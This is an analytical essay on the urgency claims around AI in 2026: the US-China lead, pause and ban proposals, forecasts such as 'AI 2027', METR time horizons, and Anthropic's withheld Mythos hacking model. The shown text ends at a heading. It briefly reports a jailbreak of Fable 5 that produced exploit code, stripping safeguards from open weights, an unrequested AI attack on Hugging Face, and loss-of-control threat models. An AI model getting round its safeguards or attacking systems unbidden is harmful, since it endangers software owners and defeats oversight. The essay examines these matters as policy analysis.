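Before July 27, outsiders could use K3 only through services that Moonshot controlled. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted on launch day that developers could not yet inspect the model or run it themselves. With the weights, anyone who has enough chips can test K3 without asking Moonshot. CAISI had already tested GLM-5.2 this way, downloading the model, running it on its own servers and reproducing two of the scores Zhipu reported.

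Satellites never gave American analysts evidence as good as these tests, because a photograph of a missile base doesn't show whether the missiles work. But failing to find an ability is weaker evidence than finding one. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated open models, because it did not try hard to elicit their best performance. A user who has the weights can also remove the safeguards.

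The weights do not reveal how the developer made the model. McGuire says the White House accused Moonshot of using banned American chips in Thailand, and nobody can confirm or refute the accusation by running K3. Investigators would need purchase records or access to the data centre.

A public model also doesn't have to show everything its developer can do. In October Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, which it had trained without hacking data because it did not want an open model to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reported this along with a Chinese proposal to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware. Both precautions are sensible, but they make measurement harder. If K3.1 Pro does badly on ExploitBench, testers will learn little about what Moonshot could build for its own government.

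Military use is also mostly hidden. The think tank's report, as translated on Huxiu, says that Chinese models can already help analyze intelligence and plan operations, but that their energy use and slow responses have limited how widely the armed forces use them. Testing K3 cannot confirm this or show what Chinese leaders intend, including whether they are seeking AGI.

### Does a review fit inside the gap?

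People who oppose safety reviews often say that America's lead is too short to allow them. If the lead is four to eight months, a 30-day government review of each new American model before its release would leave three to seven months, and a 90-day review would leave one to five. Of the year's estimates in months, only the lowest, three months, is short enough for a 90-day review to use up the whole lead.

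The forward-looking gap is the better guide here, because a Chinese company would have to match the model under review before the review ended. In the example above, the fastest follower would need 4.8 months. But a follower that started at half the leader's ability and doubled every 2.4 months would match the model before a 90-day review ended. Nobody has measured the forward-looking gap well enough to rule this out, which is a reason to prefer a 30-day review unless the longer one would catch many more problems.

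Recent practice suggests testers can do useful work in that time. The British and American institutes published their first results on K3 seven days after its launch, and CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after that model's release. The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major release. The institutes' tests covered only some of the dangers, and a thorough review of a stronger model would take longer.

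If a pre-release review lasted longer than China's lag, the best model on sale would be Chinese for a few weeks or months. The loss to the United States would be permanent only if a short lead were decisive. Even then, the company could still use the model in its own research during the review, so the supposed advantage from self-improving AI would remain. For those who think internal use is the main danger, this is a flaw in the review.

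Defenders of computer networks could suffer a more serious loss. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar hacking abilities and no safeguards, and it describes the release of such a model as irreversible. If the gap is four months and a 90-day review keeps defenders from using the new closed model, they have only about a month with it before an open one catches up. Reviewers can avoid most of this loss by giving defenders access during the review.

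## From the 2023 pause letter to the 2026 warnings about superintelligence

People who want to slow AI down also say that time is short. They first reached a wide public with this claim in March 2023, through an open letter calling for a six-month pause. By November 2026 the British prime minister and the head of the United Nations were giving similar warnings. These claims need the same evidence as claims that America must hurry to beat China.

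### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter's signatories said that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and that companies were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems nobody could understand, predict or reliably control.

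The 2023 pause letter asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. Companies and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules, audited by outsiders, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories replied, "That point is now."

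The letter contains no dated prediction. Its most alarming passage is a series of questions, such as whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. Six months was the length of the proposed pause, and the signatories did not say what would become impossible if companies carried on until October. So it would be unfair to call the letter a false alarm just because nothing terrible had happened by then, but the signatories can't claim events proved them right either.

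No company agreed to pause. Gizmodo's *Remember that letter calling for a pause on AI* (2023) compared the letter to a starting gun and noted that Amazon had promised Anthropic up to $4 billion that September. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, which he described as locked in a "race to the bottom".

The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) pointed instead to political results: a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be winning the longer contest over public opinion. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the letter, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed many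 people.

No company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in those six months. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, although Google was training its Gemini model by May. In July seven companies promised the White House to test models before release, but this fell well short of the audited rules the signatories wanted. The six months without a clearly better model did little for safety because there was no agreement on how to use the time.

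### From a pause to a ban

The institute's next big appeal, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, called for a ban on superintelligence instead of a pause. The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have signed. The statement gives no date for the danger or for the end of the ban.

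Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, asked for more in September 2026, the week world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) wrote that every country must immediately require AI companies to have licences, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on recursive self-improvement. Several of these measures would be permanent, so their supporters should be able to defend them without appealing to urgency.

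Andrea Miotti, the founder and chief executive of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in *Time* magazine that many experts expected superintelligence within five years, or by about the end of 2030 (*The AI Ban We Need*, 2025). In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. By September 2026, he was urging governments, again in *Time*, to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The 2030 date can be checked, but it only forecasts when superintelligence will arrive. The more important claim, that it would escape control, has no date.

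A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, proposes that Britain ban superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition of states. A British ban alone would leave American and Chinese companies free to keep developing it, so the proposal depends almost entirely on the coalition.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The most detailed warning came in April 2025 from a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Their scenario, "AI 2027", describes month by month how AI could automate AI research during 2027, and in one of its two endings the AI kills everyone. Vice President Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

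The scenario is full of dates, so readers could soon start checking it. In August 2025, a participant in the online discussion *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the scenario had AI scoring 85% on a well-known coding test by the end of that month, but the best score so far was about 75%. Late that year, Kokotajlo said he now expected AGI around 2030. In July 2026, he and five colleagues published a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

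Then the group moved its dates earlier again. The new forecasts are for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than its AI ones. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the member who expected this soonest, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected it during 2027. They also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

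The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the original scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance, so they concluded that the model was wrong.

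They then made new forecasts with several simpler methods, and with a filtered version of the old model:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
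| Keep only the runs of the old model that match a speed-up of 1.7 times | February 2027 |

The rough agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods use much of the same information from one company. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. If it is only 1.3, AI's share must be smaller still, and the surprise that prompted the new forecast mostly disappears. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly because the subject was urgent, and asked readers to point out mistakes.

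Even so, they handle dates better than most people who warn about AI, because they define the event, give probabilities, and say so when they are wrong. Outsiders may still struggle to check the result in 2027, since only the company would know whether it could do without its human researchers.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute and now holds the same post at Resolution, a new research organisation. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he does not claim precision. He says that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and he thinks the time to pause is now.

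Geoffrey Irving told Tom Reed in an interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, that superintelligence could arrive within two or three years. He said it could also take 10 to 20 years, and that he hoped it would.

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Guterres named no event that makes November 2027 the right deadline, which falls after he leaves office at the end of 2026.

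A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives no date for the tipping point, but it gives some dates for the government's response. The AI Security Institute was to publish details of new safety standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December, and Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027.

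| Claim | What can be checked, and when | What has no date |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Whether companies paused for six months | Loss of control |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Nothing | When superintelligence might come, and when the ban would end |
| Miotti, November 2025 | Whether superintelligence exists by about the end of 2030 | Human extinction |
| Irving, October 2026 | Very little: the decisive period is the following two to ten years | Human extinction |
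| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Whether AI can replace a company's researchers in 2027 | The harm from a misaligned AI researcher |
| Guterres, November 2026 | Whether there is a framework by November 2027 | The point at which governments would be too late |
| Burnham, November 2026 | Whether there is a compact in 2027 | The tipping point |

Nearly all the dates in the table are for new AI abilities or for remedies the claimants propose. None of the claimants gives a date by which people will have lost control.

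A date makes a forecast easier to test, even when the forecaster is very unsure. Suppose someone gives an even chance of catastrophe, equally likely to come at any time between late 2026 and late 2036. If nothing has happened by late 2031, they should lower the chance to about one in three. If nothing has happened by the end of 2036, they should admit that the forecast was wrong. Irving's actual wording cannot be tested this way, because he wrote that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and the outcome could come later.

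### How fast AI has improved

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, an evaluation organisation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. Models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer. METR fitted a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it called the model's time horizon.

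In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that time horizons now double every 3.6 months. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026. At that rate, the longest time horizon would have been about seven hours by November 2026.

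The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work. They gave AI agents real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural drawings, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%, so Fable 5.2 alone accounts for about half of the rise.

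These figures have limits. Succeeding half the time is not good enough for most jobs, and time horizons are much shorter under a stricter standard. GPT-5 had a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 25 minutes at 80%. The longest estimates are also the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range from 5 to 66 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that no existing scale measures AI ability in equal steps, so we can't infer from a steep curve how much better the models have become in general. Even without a perfect scale, going from 2.5% to 41.3% of projects in about a year is clearly very fast.

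### Why this does not prove that people will lose control

People would lose control of an AI system only if it acted against their wishes and prevented them from stopping it. Time horizons measure neither. The Remote Labor Index even rewards a kind of obedience, because it counts a project as a success only if the client would accept it.

AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that call for judgement for its November update. When models designed new AI tests for METR, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system that took control from people would probably need good judgement about people and plans, although a swarm of agents could do serious harm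 with technical skill alone.

The unrequested attack on Hugging Face is better evidence about control. Aguirre takes such incidents to mean that the companies have already lost control of their products. In one sense they had, but the damage was small and temporary, whereas the warnings about extinction concern an irreversible loss of control.

Faster progress leaves less time for safety research. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This doesn't show that the methods will fail. But if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about ten times as long in a year, and researchers have no comparable evidence that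 safety methods are improving as fast.

### False alarms and missed alarms about AI

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. This was a false alarm, but it did little harm because OpenAI could end the delay at any time.

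Two years later the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected AI to score about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% in 2025, but it reached 50% in June 2022.

| Date | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 may be too dangerous to release in full | Released in November without evident harm | False alarm |
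| August 2021 | 13% on the mathematics problems by June 2022 | 50% | Too slow |
| March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months (Amodei) | More than 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Too fast |
| April 2025 | 85% on the coding test by August ("AI 2027") | About 75% | Too fast |
| January 2026 | Time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 (Cotra) | 27 hours in November | Small |
| March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 (Cotra) | 27 hours in November | Probably too fast |
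| Early 2026 | Growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027 (*METR Time Horizons*) | No slowdown by November | Undecided |
| August 2026 | Under 4% chance that AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November (Lifland and colleagues) | METR's estimates imply 1.7 | Too slow |

These examples are not a complete count, but they include large errors in both directions, so readers can't correct a new forecast by always adding or subtracting a year. Cotra, who works at METR, decided after seven weeks that her January forecast was much too low, but it was nearly right according to the published figures. The comparison is loose because METR has since moved to harder tasks, and the latest models might well exceed 27 hours on the old ones.

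Some well-known assurances that there was plenty of time also look worse now. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In the summer of 2025 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote that forecasts of AGI in two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test". One reason he gave was that he saw no evidence that AI could compete with human scientists and technologists except in menial work such as autocomplete for coding. Cotra notes that by March 2026 AI agents had written a compiler, a complicated program that would take people weeks or months.

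Marcus quotes his old essay in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. His main forecast, that AI's basic weaknesses would not all disappear within 24 to 36 months, remains open until at least the summer of 2027. METR's results on judgement give it some support. He never argued for doing nothing, and he thinks even 10 or 20 years would not be a long time to prepare.

He also accuses people who warn about imminent AGI of having sped it up. He argues that their claims that language models would soon change the world gave the companies free publicity and persuaded the American government that it had to have the technology. He fears that nobody will listen when real AGI arrives. He is probably partly right that the warnings sped up development, since officials who believe that AGI will be decisive have a reason to race for it. But companies with popular products would have attracted investors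 without any warnings, and Marcus does not show how much difference the warnings made.

### The argument that proof will come too late

Irving argues for acting now because researchers can test their safety methods only on existing models, which are still worse than people in important respects. A method that works while people can check a model's answers may stop working once the model understands the subject better than they do. Conclusive evidence of safety would then have to come from a system already able to do the harm. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, argued similarly in TIME that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. He wrote that "we definitely can't calculate in advance what happens when", and refused to sign the pause letter because it asked for too little.

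Frisch and Peierls argued similarly about the atomic bomb in 1940. But the argument applies equally well in any year. It would have supported a pause in 2013, and also in 2023, when Amodei thinks researchers had little to learn from one. To justify a pause now, its supporters also need evidence that the dangerous systems are close. The growth in time horizons is such evidence, though it isn't conclusive.

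The argument can also undermine the case for a pause. If people can learn nothing decisive until they build a superhuman system, a pause will end with the same disagreements it began with, and under the earlier rule, people would catch few mistakes during it. Irving answers that researchers should use the time for a much wider range of theoretical and experimental work. That makes sense if theory can show which methods will keep working beyond the human level. His case for a pause would be stronger if he said which results would persuade him that it could end.

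In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. A hospital or court has to rewrite its rules, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for errors before it can hand over important work to AI. If the researchers are right, many harms will appear gradually, and institutions will have time to respond. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

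Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Irving calls this gap the largest uncertainty in his forecast, but thinks people rely on it too much. So they partly disagree about something testers can measure. Irving's shorter timelines will become more believable if METR's staff begin to find AI-designed tests useful. If several more generations of models fail to design useful tests, Kapoor and colleagues will have the better case.

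Their reply is most convincing about jobs, schools and public services, where AI has little effect until organisations adopt it. It is weaker where AI's effects don't depend on adoption by others. An AI company can use its best model for its own research as soon as the model is ready, and attackers can use AI whether or not their victims have changed their procedures. Kapoor and colleagues take automated AI research seriously, but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

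Slow institutions are also slow to defend themselves. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council that AI is changing economies, societies and security faster than institutions can adapt. He and Kapoor's group agree that institutions change slowly, but he concludes that governments must hurry. Both can be right, because a hospital's caution protects its patients from a bad diagnostic program but not its computers from hackers.

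### What these claimants stand to gain

Campaigners also have something to gain, even though they do not sell AI. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI need donations, attention and influence, and fear of superintelligence brings them all three. Irving's organisation does the kind of research that he wants the world to do more of during a pause. The "AI 2027" group would look prescient if the date in its title proved right, but it spent over a year moving its forecasts away from 2027, which suggests that it cares about more than looking prescient.

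Some supporters of a slowdown also have business interests. Elon Musk signed the pause letter about two weeks after registering his own AI company, xAI, which then had no model and would have gained from a halt to work on the most advanced ones. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. Burnham formed his view partly in conversations with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He had also heard from his government's own AI Security Institute, whose letter is the better source because its staff do not profit from selling models.

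Such interests matter most for a claim like Irving's 50% estimate, which is a personal judgement that nobody can check. His long experience makes the estimate more credible, though his present post counts slightly against it.

### What a pause would cost and how it would end

People who call for a pause would rarely suffer most if it proved unnecessary. The worst affected could include people who die waiting for a cure and countries that have barely begun to use AI. At the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke, the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants supported keeping frontier AI under human control but also wanted shared pools of AI chips for poorer regions. A ban limited to superintelligence would still allow most of what they asked for, but a halt to all training above some level of ability might not.

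A ban could also be very hard to lift. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked how anyone could prove that superintelligence was safe without first building it, according to the Marketing AI Institute. He thinks the ban in the 2025 statement would eventually require an official international institution to build superintelligence. He called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", because it would give the most powerful technology ever to governments, which already have armies and police.

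Supporters of the ban can answer that scientists might reach a consensus through theory and experiments on weaker systems, much as engineers can judge a bridge before anyone drives over it. But engineers have a reliable theory of bridges, and the AI Security Institute's letter suggests that nobody yet has one for superintelligence. The ban's first condition cannot be met until such a theory exists. Even then, the second condition would let a frightened public keep the ban in place after the scientists were satisfied. That is acceptable to someone who thinks extinction is likely, but someone who puts the risk at 1% has more reason to ask for an expiry date.

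Legislators could write a six-month pause that lapses unless they vote to renew it. Supporters would then have to show twice a year what researchers had learned and why they needed more time. The 2023 letter came close to this, but it called for a pause of "at least" six months and did not specify who would decide when it was over.

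## Claude Mythos and the time left to repair software, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic claimed that the time left to repair software was running out, a claim outsiders could test within months. It said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than nearly all people at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, so it kept Mythos Preview from the public and let selected organisations use it to repair their software first. Outside researchers soon confirmed much of what Anthropic said about the model. In June the American government made its own claim of urgency, about Anthropic's next models, and acted on it while publishing almost none of its evidence.

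### What Anthropic said in April

Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in an operating system with a reputation for security. Attackers can use such a flaw until the developer writes a repair, called a patch, and users install it.

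Anthropic feared that these abilities would spread to people who would not use them safely. It gave no date, writing only that "it will not be long" and that frontier AI would probably advance substantially in the next few months. Delay risked losing the chance to repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

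The company also wrote that defending the world's software might take years. If the window lasts months and the repairs take years, most of them will be unfinished when the window closes, so the programme could help only by getting the most important repairs done first.

Anthropic could not publish the details of flaws that nobody had patched yet. For many of them, it instead published a cryptographic hash of the written details, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word of the text. When Anthropic later releases the details, readers can recompute the hash and check that the company had already written them down in April. A claimant can use this method to keep evidence secret temporarily and let people check it later.

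### Epoch AI's review

Some people suspected exaggeration. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and did not know what part humans had played in its discoveries.

Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test Claude Mythos Preview. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly, with the clearest gains in simulated multi-step attacks. But Quinn, a technology journalist, pointed out that the tests could not show whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

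The broadest outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), was published on June 11. It used the public evidence to examine Mythos's ability to find flaws separately from its ability to exploit them, which means turning known flaws into working attacks.

Epoch AI combined about 15 tests of exploitation into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of Mythos Preview's jump came from four sets of tests. Anthropic had designed one of them, but the other three also showed a jump.

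The review also explained why some people had thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several of the tests were also so easy for both models that their scores could hardly differ.

The evidence about finding flaws was weaker, because no suitable test was hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had made public. The count was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic's partners had also begun to spend far more on looking for flaws, so the increase may not mean that they had a better tool.

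Other evidence suggested that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The startup AISLE said even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than those tools.

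Companies in the programme were more impressed. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Anthropic had given both companies early access, which may have made their assessments more favourable.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, but that its advantage in finding flaws probably lay in fewer false reports and better judgement about which flaws mattered. Fewer false reports can speed up repairs even if the model finds no flaws that older models would have missed. If a team of engineers can check 100 reports a week, it confirms 20 flaws when 20% of the reports are real and 80 when 80% are.

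The jump in exploitation supports Anthropic's warning, because an attacker needs a working attack. The doubt about finding flaws concerns the remedy. If older models could already find most flaws, organisations outside Project Glasswing could have started searching without an invitation, and funding for the search may have mattered as much as access to Mythos Preview.

### How long the window lasted

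Defenders soon found more flaws than they could repair. In a progress report of May 22, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the limit was now how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Anthropic's June 2 invitation to about 150 more organisations. Having more organisations search for flaws does not reduce the backlog of repairs, although the new members can at least patch their own systems.

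Epoch AI's figures give a rough forecast of when others would catch up. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in April, a developer on the trend would match it in about November 2026. The ends of Epoch's interval give July 2026 and May 2027. Open-weight models matter more to defenders, and in July the AI Security Institute estimated that they were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. Adding that lag to the November date gives March to June 2027 for open-weight models. All these dates would come sooner if progress sped up.

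The results so far fit this forecast better than the fear that the window would close within weeks. On June 30 Anthropic still said that no other model was as good at finding and exploiting flaws as Mythos 5, the slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview. A rival could have matched Mythos Preview without matching Mythos 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which appeared that month, worried American officials enough that they asked for a limited release. There is therefore no exact date on which a rival matched Mythos Preview.

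The open-weight model Kimi K3 was still well behind in the British and American tests in July. Moonshot left hacking data out of its October model, so it is unclear how close Chinese developers could have come since then.

Anthropic itself was the first company to offer the public a model of this class. On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Project Glasswing, it released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but with strong safeguards against hacking. By then, the time left to repair software depended both on whether those safeguards held and on what competitors could build.

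### Did Anthropic gain from the warning?

Anthropic had several reasons to make Mythos Preview sound dangerous. Describing a model as too powerful to sell is striking publicity, and the company was heading for a share sale. Project Glasswing gave Anthropic closer ties to some of the world's largest software buyers, who would pay for the model once their free use ran out. In the announcement, Anthropic also argued that such abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, which is its usual argument for restricting chip exports.

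But a company that only wanted attention could have advertised the model and sold it. Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales while its competitors were selling their models. The free use cost Anthropic less than $100 million, since companies normally charge more than their costs, but it took computing power that could have served paying customers. Because the warning cost Anthropic money, it is better evidence than one that brought only benefits.

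It is hard to judge how much better, because outsiders do not know what the nine weeks of sales would have been worth. By June they hardly needed to know, because the patched flaws, the government tests and Epoch AI's review had given them evidence that did not depend on Anthropic's motives.

The restriction was also fairly easy to undo. If the alarm had been false, Anthropic could have released the model the next day, as OpenAI eventually released GPT-2, and customers would have lost some weeks of access to a useful product. If Anthropic had ignored a real alarm, the victims of the attacks would have included hospitals and banks that had never bought anything from it. Under the earlier rule, even a small chance of such attacks justified a delay of this length.

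### The order of June 12

Fable 5 was on sale for three days before the government acted.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signed an order for voluntary testing of frontier models |
| June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department put both under export controls, and Anthropic switched them off |
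| June 26 | The department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifted the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restored Fable 5 |

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. It barred all foreign nationals from the two models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had to disable the models for everyone. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. With a few days' notice, it might have kept some American customers connected.

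Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the two legal grounds for the controls. One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other was a rule against exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both uses were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had advised companies three times since 2009 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power.

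The letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order either. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official told reporters that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. If so, officials had at least tried a milder step.

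The other company was Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and belonged to Project Glasswing, so it had little to gain from a false alarm.

Anthropic then gave weaker models the same problems. Many of them could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including one of Moonshot's older Kimi models, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the order kept from them. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but others could repeat the test because most of the models were commercially available.

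### Was the haste justified?

Officials could not know on June 12 how much the jailbreak unlocked. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one kind of behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given anyone with an account most of the abilities of Mythos 5, and attackers could have done permanent harm within days. That possibility could justify switching the model off for a weekend.

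It does not justify skipping the check. Anthropic says that on the day the order arrived, it compared the reported flaws with what other public models could find. The Commerce Department has its own testers at CAISI, who could have repeated the comparison in a few days. Anthropic also says the American government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so officials had an earlier chance to look.

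Neither Anthropic nor Mayer Brown mentions an expiry date or a scheduled review in describing the order, although the law it relied on refers to interim controls. An order that lapsed after seven days would have forced the department to justify the controls in writing by June 19. Instead, most users had to wait without knowing what would bring the controls to an end.

Much of the harm fell on customers all over the world. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales and had to shut its own foreign staff out of its best models. The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it also hurt defenders. Selected organisations had been using Mythos 5 to look for flaws, and they lost it for two weeks. On June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating to restore it to more of its American and foreign partners.

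The government also had a stake, though not a financial one. It had been fighting Anthropic in court since earlier in the year over the Defense Department's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. The dispute is a reason to want the evidence made public, but it doesn't show that the government's concern was insincere, since officials made a similar request of OpenAI two weeks later.

### What changed before July 1

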